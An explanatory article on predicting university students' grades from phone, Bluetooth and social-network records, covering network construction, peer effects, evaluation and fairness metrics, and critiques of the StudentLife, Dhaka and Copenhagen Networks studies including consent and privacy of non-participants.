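# Predicting university students' grades from phone and social-network activity: accuracy, privacy and fairness

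## What phone and network records contain, and how grade prediction is scored

Predicting students' grades from their phone and social-network activity is part of educational data mining, which applies statistics and machine learning to records of teaching and learning. Researchers collect records of students' calls, texts, meetings and social media use, then fit a statistical model that estimates whether a student will get low, middling or high grades. These predictions are usually meant to give early warning. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, describe such systems as a way to find students at risk, offer them help and raise graduation rates. Universities already hold simpler information about the same students, especially their earlier grades, so the case for phone data depends on whether adding it improves the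 predictions. Much of the published evidence comes from students at the Technical University of Denmark who carried research phones between 2013 and 2015.

### From log lines to a network

Every phone keeps a log of its calls and messages. Communication metadata are the part of that log that records who contacted whom, when and for how long, without anything that the two people said or wrote. Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study*, released records from the Danish students with one call on each line. An invented line in their format reads:

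`153000, 212, 47, 95`

In one phone log, each call record contains the time, caller, recipient and duration in seconds. For example, student 212 called student 47 after 153,000 seconds (42.5 hours) of recording, and they talked for 95 seconds. A duration of −1 marks a missed call. For a text message, the log contains only the time, sender and recipient. Some logs contain more detail. The University of Notre Dame's *Communication Event Data*, from a study of its own students that ran for over four years, include each message's type and length. They also include people outside the study whom participants called or texted, identified by code numbers.

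Calls and texts require someone to do something. Passive sensing is automatic recording by a phone or wearable device while its owner does nothing, and proximity data are the most important product of it here. Every five minutes each Danish student's phone sent out a Bluetooth probe, and other devices within about ten metres answered with an identifier. An invented scan line looks much like the call:

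`153300, 47, 212, -71`

One Bluetooth record shows that the phones of students 47 and 212 were in range of each other during the five minutes starting at second 153,300. The last figure in the record is the signal strength, and a value further from zero means the phones were further apart or had more between them. Two friends at lunch and two strangers in adjacent library seats can produce the same record. Sometimes phone A detects phone B but B does not detect A, as the data repository IEEE DataPort notes of a similar Bluetooth dataset. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore kept the stronger of the two readings and discarded which phone had detected the other.

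A network consists of points, in this case students, and links between the pairs that satisfy some rule. Suppose that a log contains these four calls:

| Time (seconds) | Caller | Receiver | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153000 | 212 | 47 | 95 |
| 160200 | 47 | 212 | 310 |
| 171000 | 212 | 305 | −1 |
| 239400 | 305 | 12 | 40 |

The Notre Dame documentation describes how to convert call records into network links. The researcher chooses a time window, adds up the calls between each pair of people regardless of who called whom, and counts how many different people each student was in touch with. The two calls between 212 and 47 become one link, and 305 and 12 have another. A student's peers are the people they are linked to, and the number of peers is the student's degree centrality. Student 212 has one peer if missed calls don't count and two if they do.

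The definition of a link has a larger effect on how many peers a student appears to have. When Sapiezynski and colleagues counted any Bluetooth contact as a link, students had about 2 peers on average in a five-minute window and about 30 in a 24-hour window. Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Social Networks*, reanalysed the Danish data with a much stricter rule. They counted at most one meeting per pair in any 15 minutes, combined meetings, calls and texts into a single score, and linked two students only if their score was in the top tenth of pairs on their study programme. They report an average degree (links per student) of 3.9 in the median programme, which they compare to a "handful" of friends. That figure appears to be double the correct value. Their smallest programme has 12 students (66 pairs) and 7 links, which gives an average of 1.2 peers each, but the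 paper reports 2.33. The figures for the largest programme show the same doubling. Even with this corrected, average degree would mostly reflect the size of the programme, because the rule always keeps a tenth of the pairs.

Einsiedler and colleagues caution that all work on these data is limited because the network omits friends who did not take part in the study, and because students in 2013 used text messages and Facebook far more than students do now.

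### Why linked students have similar grades

Students in such networks tend to have grades similar to their friends' grades. Kassarnig, Mones and colleagues (2017), in *Academic Performance and Behavioral Patterns*, list three possible reasons: students may choose friends who resemble them, friends may influence each other, or something outside the friendship, such as a shared teacher, may affect both.

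Homophily, as McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define it in *Birds of a Feather*, means that contact between similar people occurs more often than contact between dissimilar people. They distinguish the similarity that results from the mix of available people from any similarity beyond that. In a class of 100 with 20 low performers, about 19% of a low performer's friends would be low performers on average if they were chosen at random, so only the excess over 19% is evidence about how friendships form.

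A peer effect is a change in a student's performance caused by the people around that student. It is very hard to distinguish from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, using observational data alone. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him, or the two may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills may have led each of them to jump.

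Their general argument applies directly to grades. Suppose that some unrecorded trait, say diligence, affects both a student's grades and the student's choice of friends. Joey's grades last term are then evidence of his diligence. Because diligent students befriend each other, his grades are also evidence of his friend Ian's diligence, which affects Ian's grades this term. So Joey's old grades predict Ian's new ones even if neither student influences the other. Adding Ian's own earlier grades to the analysis does not remove this correlation. To isolate any influence between friends, the researcher has to measure the traits that affect grades or those that affect friendships, or else make strong assumptions.

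Random assignment avoids the problem because students don't choose their roommates. *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001) studied 1,589 first-year students at Dartmouth College, where staff shuffled housing forms by hand. When a roommate's grade point average (GPA) was one point higher, the student's own GPA was 0.12 points higher on average. Roommates influence each other, so 0.12 doesn't measure one-way influence, but without any peer effect the GPAs of random roommates should not be associated at all. Shared conditions in a building, such as noise or bad lighting, could also produce an association, so Sacerdote paired students with a random non-roommate on the same floor and found none.

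Cao, Zhou and Gao (2024), in *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance*, found a modest effect among 5,272 students at a Chinese university who were assigned to four-person rooms in a plausibly random way. A 100-point rise in roommates' earlier GPA was associated with a 5-point rise in the student's later GPA, and the coefficient for the student's own earlier GPA was 16 times as large. At Dartmouth the association had disappeared by the final year, while in China similarity between roommates tended to grow over five semesters. Living arrangements may explain the difference, since only 16% of the Dartmouth students kept any of the same roommates after the first year, while the Chinese students stayed together until graduation.

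When students choose their own friends, the similarity in friends' grades seems to come mostly from students picking friends who perform like them. Smirnov and Thurner (2016), in *Formation of homophily in academic performance*, followed about 6,000 students at a Moscow university and 655 pupils at a Moscow school, and inferred friendships from "likes" on the social network VK. Over three and a half years, their index of similarity in grades rose from 0.24 to 0.40 at the university. It rose almost as much when they replaced each student's grades with that student's average, so the rise came mostly from changes in friendships. They found no sign that friends with high grades improve the grades of weaker students. This does not really conflict with the finding on Chinese roommates, because a regression on observational data like theirs could easily miss an effect that small.

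More recent work still allows for bias from how people choose their friends. *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data* (2026) covers school pupils who pick their own study partners, perhaps for unrecorded reasons that also affect exam results. The analysis corrects for this by using the seating plan, which it treats as independent of those reasons.

If friends have similar grades, a friend's grades can help predict a student's own, whatever the reason for the similarity. Kassarnig and colleagues suggest that peers' grades may stand in for the student's own past record, which their model did not have. A university that wants to intervene needs to know why friends' grades are similar, because placing a struggling student among better ones helps only to the extent that peers affect each other's grades.

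### Building and testing a predictor

A model makes its predictions from features, which are numbers that describe each student, such as degree centrality, the mean GPA of the people the student texts, and the share of classes attended. The researcher also needs known outcomes for some students, usually performance tiers, which are low, middle and high groups based on GPA. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its predictions from the features match the true tiers of one group of students, the training set, as closely as possible. The researcher then gives the model the features of other students, without their tiers, and compares its predictions with their true tiers.

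Almost any model would look good if tested on the same students it was trained on. A flexible enough model can in effect memorize that the student with 14 peers and 37 calls a week got low grades. It would score 100% on the students it had already seen but might do no better than chance on new ones. The risk grows when a study has few students and many features, because some combination of features will separate the grade tiers by accident.

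When there are only a few hundred students, holding some back for testing leaves noticeably less data for training, so researchers commonly use ten-fold cross-validation, as Kassarnig and colleagues did. They divide the students into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this until every part has been the test set once. Each student's grade is therefore predicted by a model that was not trained on that student. In a network, the training and test data are slightly less separate, because a held-back student's grade can still enter the features of friends in the training set. All ten parts also come from the same group of students in the same years, so the result does not show how well the model would predict grades for a new intake.

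Forecasting a grade differs from explaining one that a student has already earned, because a forecast may use only data that exist before the grade does. Kassarnig and colleagues cite a model by Nghe and colleagues that meets this condition, using GPA after the second year to help predict GPA after the third. Their own model used peers' GPAs as features and the student's GPA as the target. A university could not run a model in October if it needed the grades that a student's friends would get in January. Kassarnig and colleagues explain that they wanted to rank influences on performance, and they warn readers to keep the overlap between features and target in mind before treating the work as prediction. Researchers in this field use "predict" for both kinds of work, but an accuracy figure from one does not carry over to the other.

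### Scoring a class of 100

Accuracy is the share of all students whom a model places in the correct group. In a hypothetical class of 20 low, 60 middle and 20 high performers, a model that labels every student "middle" is 60% accurate but identifies none of the low performers.

A baseline is the score of a trivial or simple predictor like this one, against which a real model has to show its worth. Now suppose that a real model produces these results:

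| True tier | Predicted low | Predicted middle | Predicted high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| Middle | 9 | 42 | 9 | 60 |
| High | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 56 | 22 | 100 |

Its accuracy is (12 + 42 + 12) / 100, or 66%, only six points above the lazy model's. Recall is the share of students truly in a group whom the model places in that group. For low performers, it is 12 out of 20, or 60%, compared with 0% for the lazy model. Precision is the share of students placed in a group who truly belong there. The model labels 22 students as low performers and is right about 12, so its precision for that group is 55%. An adviser who called all 22 would make ten unnecessary calls and miss eight low performers.

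The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number that is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the low performers it comes to 0.57. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall values of all the groups, so each group counts equally regardless of its size. The model scores (60% + 70% + 60%) / 3, or 63%. A model that puts every student in the middle tier scores (0% + 100% + 0%) / 3, or 33%, the same as the average score from guessing at random among three tiers.

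Accuracy depends on the cut-offs between tiers as well as on the model. Kassarnig and colleagues made their three groups equal in size, so their baseline accuracy is 33.3%, and an accuracy of 58% is well above it. In the invented class, labelling every student "middle" would be more than 58% accurate.

Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) give a real example of the same problem in *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*. In their data on American law students, about eight students passed the bar exam for each one who failed. The AdaFair model reached an accuracy of 0.89 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, which is what a model would score if it predicted that every student would pass.

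### Fairness between groups

A model can do well on average and badly for some of the students. Let the invented class have 50 men and 50 women, with 10 low performers among each, and let the 22 students whom the model flags as low divide as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 50 | 50 |
| Low performers | 10 | 10 |
| Low performers flagged | 8 | 4 |
| Other students flagged | 3 | 7 |

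In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags a student as a low performer, Y = 1 means the student actually is one, and A is the student's gender, w or m.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m)$$

The invented model satisfies demographic parity because it flags 11 of the 50 men and 11 of the 50 women. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, regard this measure as seriously flawed. One reason, shown in the table, is that a model can flag equal shares of both groups even when most of the men it flags are low performers and most of the women are not. They also object that a perfect model fails the measure when the groups really do differ. If 14 of the 20 low performers were men, for example, it would flag 28% of the men and 12% of the women.

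Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, requires equal recall among those for whom a positive prediction is deserved:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=m)$$

The model fails badly here because it finds 80% of the struggling men and 40% of the struggling women. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) credits Zafar and colleagues with independently reaching an equivalent definition.

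Equalised odds is stricter. It requires the same rate of flags among the low performers of both groups, and also the same rate among everyone else:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=w) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=m), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The model also fails the additional condition, because it wrongly flags 3 of 40 men (7.5%) and 7 of 40 women (17.5%). *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives "error rate balance" as another name for equalised odds, which reflects its link with disparate mistreatment, a difference between social groups in how often a predictor errs about them. The model misses 60% of the struggling women and 20% of the struggling men, and equalised odds holds only when men and women have equal rates of both errors. Removing gender from the features would not guarantee equal rates, since other features can reveal it, a problem that Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings.

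Dunkelau and Duong argue that equalised odds suits grade prediction best. In lending, every applicant wants to be approved. In grade prediction, struggling students benefit from being flagged because help follows, while students who are doing fine are better off without a flag, so missed students and false flags both matter. Equal opportunity compares only one kind of error, determined by which outcome is labelled positive, a choice that is easy to overlook. Le Quy and colleagues label "pass" as positive. In their worked example of 100 students, the model correctly identifies 89% of the women and 86% of the men who pass, a gap of under three points. Among the students who fail, it correctly identifies 60% of the women and 50% of the men. A university that wants to find struggling students needs to know about this ten-point gap, which equal opportunity doesn't measure when "pass" is the positive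 label.

None of these measures shows whether a model is useful. In the law school data, AdaFair had a gap of zero on all three and came out as the fairest model, presumably because it predicted that every candidate would pass. Equal opportunity and equalised odds also can't detect bias in the grades themselves, since both treat the recorded grade as correct. Dunkelau and Duong concede that a model that satisfied equalised odds perfectly would still reproduce biased grading. Small groups are a more ordinary problem. If a class has ten struggling women, identifying one more or one fewer of them changes the model's recall for that group by ten percentage points.

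## Early American studies: grades predicted from the phones of a few dozen students

The earliest attempts to predict university grades from phone sensors used data from a few dozen American students and measured much more than calls and texts. In the StudentLife study, first published in 2014, 48 students at Dartmouth College carried phones that recorded their movements, whereabouts and surrounding sounds through the ten-week spring term of 2013. Wang, Harari and colleagues (2015), in *SmartGPA*, used these records to estimate the GPAs of the group's 30 undergraduates, since Dartmouth's graduate students do not have GPAs. Their model relied on what each student did and felt, such as how long they studied and how stressed they said they were, and did not use friends' grades.

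All the participants took the same course in smartphone programming. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017) report in *StudentLife* that 75 students enrolled in the course, 60 joined the study and 48 finished, 38 of them men. The team emailed students whose phones stopped uploading data, and gave fitness bands and phones to some of those who supplied the most data. Thirty-seven students carried a study phone alongside their own. A study phone in a bag can record movement and sound, but its logs miss calls and texts made on the student's own phone. The team collected call and text logs, scrambled so that nobody could recover the numbers or messages, but did not use them in the grade model.

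The professor who ran the study could see students' survey answers and sensor data during the term. Two students had missed lectures and assignments for several weeks, and the professor gave them incomplete grades instead of failing ones. They finished the work over the summer and returned in the fall. This was probably good for the students, but it means someone with access to the data used to predict grades changed some of those grades.

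### Turning sensor readings into behaviour

A phone's sensors produce sound levels, vibrations and lists of nearby Wi-Fi stations. The researchers needed rules to turn these into hours of study or numbers of conversations:

| Behaviour | Data | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Microphone | Software checks 15-millisecond slices of sound for human speech and groups them into conversations |
| Physical activity | Motion sensor | A ten-minute period is active if enough of its readings show movement |
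| Co-location | Bluetooth | Count the devices nearby |
| Class attendance | Location and timetable | The phone is at the class for at least 90% of the scheduled time |
| Studying | Location | The phone stays in a known study area for at least 20 minutes |
| Partying | Location and microphone | The phone spends at least 30 minutes in a fraternity or sorority house, with enough noise around it |

The conversation software detected speech near a student but did not record what people said or identify who was speaking. A student reading alone beside a noisy table would therefore appear to be socializing. The researchers used location data to exclude lectures, which would otherwise have inflated the conversation time of diligent students.

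Studying was harder to measure. Wang and colleagues labelled libraries, laboratories and certain cafés as study areas, and treated a still phone and quiet surroundings as signs of focus. They concede that a student in the library might be napping or reading a sports blog, that some people work well in noisy cafés, and that their method could mistake the noise of a study group for distraction. They also missed any studying done elsewhere.

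To measure partying, the researchers split each visit to a fraternity or sorority house into ten-minute windows and used a clustering program to divide the windows into two groups by noise and movement. The groups differed in noise but, surprisingly, not in movement. The researchers checked the result against the college's known party nights, Wednesday, Friday and Saturday. It mostly matched, although Thursday also came out as a popular night. This shows that the measure follows the campus's weekly pattern of parties, but not how often it is right about a particular student on a particular night.

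The original StudentLife analysis compared term-long averages with grades. Students who were around more conversation had higher spring GPAs, and those whose phones detected more Bluetooth devices had higher cumulative GPAs (the average over all their terms so far). Wang and colleagues added measures of change. A slope is how quickly a behaviour rose or fell over the term, or over half of it. A breakpoint is the day the trend changed, which they found by checking whether two straight lines fitted a student's daily data better than one. They calculated many of these measures separately for day, evening and night. Including the questionnaires, they had 193 features for 30 students.

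### How the lasso chose seven features

An ordinary linear regression gives each feature a weight, multiplies the student's value by that weight, and adds up the results. With 193 weights to adjust and only 30 GPAs to match, it can usually fit every GPA exactly, even if the features are random numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore used the lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), a form of regression that penalizes large weights. It finds the weights that minimize

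$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i-\beta_0-x_i^{T}\beta\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

N is the number of students, yᵢ is student i's GPA, xᵢ is the list of that student's p feature values, β₀ is a starting value that is the same for every student, and β is the list of weights. The first term measures how far the predictions are from the actual GPAs. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights and multiplies the total by λ, which the researcher sets.

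If λ is zero, the penalty disappears and the result is ordinary regression. Otherwise, the penalty rises by λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero. This rate applies even to tiny weights, so a feature that reduces the prediction error more slowly than the penalty rises gets a weight of exactly zero. The lasso thus selects features as well as shrinking their weights. If λ is large enough, no features remain and the model predicts β₀ for everyone.

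For cumulative GPA, seven of the 193 features kept a weight:

| Feature | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Day when the trend in night-time conversation length changed | Phone sensors | 0.3467 |
| Change in evening conversation length over the term | Phone sensors | −0.6100 |
| Time spent studying | Phone sensors | 0.0728 |
| Positive mood | Pop-up questions | 0.0930 |
| Change in positive mood after midterm | Pop-up questions | −0.1215 |
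| Change in stress over the term | Pop-up questions | −2.6832 |
| Conscientiousness | Personality questionnaire | 0.0449 |

Only three of the seven features came from sensors. The others required students to answer questions, including questions about mood and stress several times a day. Wang and colleagues do not report how well the three sensor features predict grades on their own, so their result cannot be credited to passive sensing alone.

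The weights are also hard to interpret. The paper describes rescaling every feature to between 0 and 1. If each feature filled that range, the student whose stress rose most would have a predicted GPA 2.7 points below that of the student whose stress fell most, other things being equal. That gap is huge for a group whose GPAs had a standard deviation of only 0.4. Perhaps the table gives weights in the features' original units, in which case their sizes can't be compared.

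Students whose evening conversations grew longer in the second half of term tended to have higher GPAs (a correlation of 0.37), yet the model gives a negative weight to growth in their length over the whole term. Such results are common when features overlap, and they make the weights a poor basis for advice to students.

### How good is an error of 0.18?

The predicted cumulative GPAs had a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones and differed from them by an average of 0.179 grade points (the mean absolute error). Wang and colleagues write that the model predicts GPA "within ±0.179", but this is an average, so some students' predictions missed by more. The correlation also ignores any constant error, and would still be 0.81 if every prediction were half a point higher.

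An error of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 4 is small partly because these students' GPAs were close together, with a mean of 3.42 and a standard deviation of 0.398. The paper does not report the error from predicting 3.42 for everyone, but it can be estimated. In a bell-shaped distribution, the average distance from the mean is about 80% of the standard deviation, which gives 0.32 here. If the GPAs were as skewed as the same students' spring grades, the figure would be nearer 0.26. On these estimates, the model reduced the error by between about a third and just under a half, which would be a real improvement if it held for new students.

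The evidence that the model would work on new students is weak. Wang and colleagues set λ and the weights using leave-one-out cross-validation, which works like the ten-fold kind but holds back one student at a time. They had already compared the lasso with other kinds of model in a similar way. They don't report testing the finished model on any other students. When a researcher tries several settings and reports the best score, that score is usually better than the one the model would get on new students.

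The large number of features adds to the problem. With 193 unrelated features and 30 students, the strongest correlation with GPA would typically reach about 0.5 by chance, or a little less if the features overlapped as much as these do. Study time had a correlation of 0.52 with GPA, and conscientiousness 0.55. The link with conscientiousness is still believable because earlier research on much larger samples also found it. No such research supported a link between GPA and the day a student's night-time conversations began to change.

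Even if the test had been clean, 30 students would leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.64 to 0.91. There were also very few weak students to learn from. If the GPAs were roughly bell-shaped, only four or five of the 30 were below 3.0, Wang and colleagues' cutoff for low performers. They acknowledge that their sample was small, leaned towards high performers and may have been biased towards science students.

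The same method failed to predict the GPA that students earned during the ten weeks of recording. Twenty-three measures had statistically significant correlations with that term's GPA, including partying (−0.40) and study time (0.38), but the lasso gave every feature a weight of zero, so it predicted 3.40 for all 30 students, with an average error of 0.53. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the skewed grades, since most students did well and a few did very badly. The small number of courses may also have contributed, because a term's GPA comes from only three and one bad exam can change it a lot.

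This failure matters more for early warning than the success with cumulative GPA, because advisers need to know how the current term will turn out, and the phone data didn't help predict that. Twenty-two of the 30 undergraduates were in their third or fourth year, so most of the grades in their cumulative GPAs dated from before the phones began recording. In predicting cumulative GPA, the model was mostly estimating how well students had done before the study.

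### Comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth

Sano, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Recognizing academic performance, sleep quality, stress level, and mental health*, collected 30 days of data from each of 66 participants, using phones, surveys and sensors worn day and night. They tried to sort people into high and low groups for GPA, sleep quality, stress and mental health. With phone and sensor data alone, accuracy across the four outcomes ranged from 67% to 92%, so 92% is not necessarily the accuracy for grades.

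For grades, Sano and colleagues' two groups were the top 20% and bottom 20% of students by GPA, according to *Towards Human-Centered Early Prediction Models for Academic Performance in Real-World Contexts* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a later study that made predictions from the first week of term. If Sano and colleagues took these fifths from all 66 participants, each group had about 13 students, and classifying one more student correctly would raise the accuracy by about four percentage points.

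Leaving out the middle 60% of students makes the task much easier because it removes those near the cut-off. They are the hardest to classify, since a small difference in GPA puts them on one side or the other. Suppose that a score based on phone data has a correlation of 0.5 with GPA, and that both are bell-shaped. A researcher who uses the score to sort a whole class into an upper and a lower half will classify 67% of students correctly. If the researcher drops the middle 60% and uses the same score to separate the top fifth from the bottom fifth, the figure rises to 78%.

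A university can't leave out the middle students, because it would need to know everyone's grades already. If it uses the same score in a class of 100 and contacts the 20 students with the lowest values, only about nine of them will be in the bottom fifth by GPA. The other 11 will be false alarms, mostly students from the middle, and the university will miss 11 of the 20 students it wanted to find. A score that is 78% accurate in the extreme-group test therefore has a recall and precision of about 44% when used on the whole class.

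Comparing the strongest and weakest students is still a reasonable way to look for behaviours that differ with grades, since any difference should be largest between those groups. But the accuracy from such a comparison doesn't apply to a whole class. Despite its problems, SmartGPA did at least try to predict the GPA of every undergraduate in the study.

### Seven days of app use

A later study in Bangladesh collected far less data on each student. Ahmed, Rony and colleagues (2023), in *A Minimalistic Approach to Predict and Understand the Relation of App Usage*, recruited 124 undergraduates at a university in Dhaka before their final exams in spring 2019. Android phones already log when their owner opens and closes each app. The researchers' tool copied the last seven days of this log, usually in under a second, and did not need to run in the background or use the microphone or location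 sensors. With the students' permission, the university supplied their cumulative GPAs.

Total time on the phone had no clear relation to GPA. Students who picked up their phones more often had somewhat lower GPAs (a rank correlation of −0.24), as did those who spent more time on video apps (−0.21). Use of productivity apps had a correlation of 0.21 with GPA, and use of social media had almost none. Students with a GPA below 3.0 spent about 501 minutes on video apps in the week, compared with 287 minutes for those at 3.5 or above. Ahmed and colleagues left the students in between out of this comparison but included them when testing their predictions.

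The researchers had complete data for 121 students, and used 84 to build nine models and 37 to test them. The most accurate was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts a student's GPA from the GPAs of students with similar app use. Its average error was 0.36 grade points on the 37 test students and 0.46 in cross-validation on the other 84. Models usually do worse on new students than in development, so the lower error was probably partly due to luck in which students ended up in the test group and which of the nine models happened to suit them.

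The choice of features raises a further doubt. Ahmed and colleagues started with 720 features and kept 44 that correlated significantly with GPA. Among 720 features unrelated to GPA, about 36 would do so by chance, although the final selection drew on a smaller pool because it excluded some kinds of feature. If they calculated the correlations on all 121 students, the test students' grades also influenced which features were chosen.

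GPAs varied more in Dhaka than at Dartmouth, with a standard deviation of about 0.63, so an error of 0.36 in Dhaka is not necessarily twice as bad as an error of 0.18 at Dartmouth. The table compares each reported error with an estimate of the error from predicting the same GPA for every student. The lower end of each estimated range assumes grades are as skewed as Dartmouth's spring grades, and the upper end assumes they follow a bell curve.

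| Prediction | Reported error | Error with one guess for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, cumulative GPA | 0.18 | 0.26–0.32 (estimate) |
| Wang and colleagues, spring-term GPA | 0.53 | 0.53 (reported) |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 37 test students | 0.36 | 0.42–0.51 (estimate) |
| Ahmed and colleagues, cross-validation | 0.46 | 0.42–0.51 (estimate) |

The cross-validation error in Dhaka is within the range expected from guessing the same grade for every student, so the app data may have added little or nothing. The error on the test students is lower than such a guess would give, but there were only 37 of them.

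Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues compared their model with students' earlier grades. Last term's cumulative GPA would be very hard to improve on as a predictor of this term's, since for a third-year student it already contains most of the same grades. A university can also look it up without collecting any new data.

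## The Copenhagen Networks Study: what was recorded and who agreed to it

The Copenhagen Networks Study had about twenty times as many participants as StudentLife. They all studied at the Technical University of Denmark, most in the same year, so their phones could record friendships as well as individual habits. The researchers ran a pilot in 2012 and began handing out about 1,000 phones for the main study in the summer of 2013. Their work on attendance and grades uses data from the 2013/14 and 2014/15 academic years, although *Dose–response functions and surrogate models for exploring social contagion* dates the whole project to 2012–2016.

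### What the phones recorded

Most earlier large studies of human contact used one kind of data, often a phone company's call records. Call records can miss friendships, since friends who meet every day may have little reason to call. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* (Stopczynski, Sekara and colleagues, 2014) describes a study that collected several kinds of data from the same people. Each participant received an LG Nexus 4 smartphone and put their own SIM card in it, which made it their main phone. Its logs therefore covered their everyday calls and texts, unlike most of the phone logs at Dartmouth.

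The main study combined these data:

| Source | Contents | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and texts | Who contacted whom and when, and the length of calls | Daily copy of the phone's log |
| Bluetooth | Nearby devices and their signal strength | Every five minutes |
| Location | The phone's best estimate of its position | Every five minutes |
| Other phone data | Wi-Fi networks and phone masts in range, screen on or off, battery level | Throughout the day |
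| Facebook (optional) | Friends, posts, likes, groups, religion, political views and more | Every 24 hours |
| Questionnaire | 310 questions on personality, health and background | Every semester |
| University records | Course grades and timetables | By course |

The questionnaire included standard tests for depression, loneliness, stress and self-esteem. An anthropologist also spent a year with about 60 of the students, joining their classes, parties and trips, to learn things that sensors can't detect, such as why a friendship ended.

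The phones did not record what people said in calls, and Facebook did not let outside software read private messages. For text messages, Sapiezynski and colleagues write that they neither captured nor stored any content, but Stopczynski and colleagues list a "one-way hash of content" among the items in the log. A hash is a code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can reverse the computation to recover the text. Someone with the log and the program could still compute the code for "on my way" and find every message that consisted of those words, unless the researchers had mixed in a secret key. The 2014 paper takes its text-message figures from the pilot, so the main study may have dropped the hashes.

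Participants who connected their Facebook accounts to the study shared the status updates they wrote, publicly or to friends, and the contents of their News Feed, the page that shows a user their friends' posts.

### Consent and the right to leave

New students learned about the study from a pamphlet sent with the university's acceptance letter. They registered online, where they accepted a consent form in Danish that described the study's purpose, who was responsible for it, and participants' rights and obligations. The system stored each student's username, the time, and the version of the form they had accepted. To get the use of a new smartphone, students also had to complete the questionnaire and pay a small cash deposit, which was mainly meant to make them take care of the phone.

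The Danish Data Protection Agency approved the collection, anonymization and storage of the data. Rod, Dissing and colleagues (2018), who used the data to study sleep in *Overnight smartphone use*, note that Danish law did not require approval from the national health-research ethics committee for their work.

Stopczynski and colleagues define privacy as the difference between what participants understand and agree to and what actually happens to their data. By that definition, a signed form is not enough. They admit that students "tended to accept any terms presented to them without thorough analysis". They therefore built a web page where participants could see which programs had access to their data and change the permissions, and a viewer where participants could look through the data. They also gave talks, wrote blog posts and answered questions on Facebook.

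Participants could leave at any time and have their data deleted. Sapiezynski and colleagues report that only one student withdrew after using the tools for viewing personal data. This is weak evidence that the others were comfortable with what they saw, because students who never looked had nothing to react to. In the pilot, only some participants repeatedly used an app that showed them their own movements and meetings.

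Participants agreed to take part in research, and Stopczynski and colleagues do not describe using the data to decide how the university treated anyone. Whether the same consent would be valid if a university collected such data for its own purposes is a separate legal question.

### Who joined

Rod and colleagues report that 979 of the 3,329 students invited (29%) took part. The researchers first invited new students, then turned to older ones when interest levelled off. According to *High perceived stress and social interaction behaviour among young adults* (2019), 584 of the 1,333 first-year students invited (44%) accepted. If both counts are right, about 20% of the older students joined.

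About 22% or 23% of the participants were women, compared with 32% of all students who started at the university in 2013. Rod and colleagues consider this a good match, but the study had about 225 women, and at 32% it would have had about 313. Part of the gap may come from the older participants, whose year groups could have had a different share of women. With so few women, any estimate of how well a model works for them has a wide margin of error, especially for women with low grades.

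Kassarnig, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Class attendance, peer similarity, and academic performance in a large field study* that participants also had higher grades than the average student. They argue that the patterns should hold more widely because grades and attendance still varied a lot among the participants. That is reasonable for a general link between behaviour and grades, but less reassuring for early warning, because the students a university most wants to find were probably the least likely to join.

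The number of students shrinks further in each analysis. Rod and colleagues had the answers and phone data they needed for 815 people. Psylla, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2017), in *The role of gender in social network organization*, left out anyone with three active weeks or fewer in nine months, which left 166 women and 601 men. The model that sorts students into performance tiers uses the 538 with complete data. Students who drop out of a study, or often let their phones run flat, may well differ from the others in ways that affect grades. The loss does not seem to have changed the balance of men and women much. The sample in *The role of gender* is still 22% women, and *Measuring social integration and tie strength with smartphone and survey data* (2018) found no relation between gender and missing phone data.

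### Friends and strangers who had not joined

A phone log contains both ends of every call, so the study collected data on people who had never agreed to take part. The software recorded all of a participant's calls and texts and gave each person at the other end a unique identifier. In about a year, the pilot phones also detected 153,208 different devices by Bluetooth, nearly all of which must have belonged to people outside the study or been equipment such as headsets. Stopczynski and colleagues describe no procedure for asking these outsiders for permission.

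The researchers mostly left people outside the study out of their analyses. Kassarnig and colleagues ignored all contact with these outsiders when they built the networks for their grade model. They had no grades for them anyway. Stopczynski and colleagues did count calls and texts with outsiders when they charted how active participants were at different times of the week.

Excluding people outside the study protects them to some extent, but it also removes many real friendships from the data. If 44% of first-years joined regardless of what their friends did, both first-years in a friendship would be in the study only 19% of the time (0.44 × 0.44). The true figure was probably higher, since friends tend to sign up together. Even so, a student with few peers in these data may be lonely, or may have friends who declined to take part.

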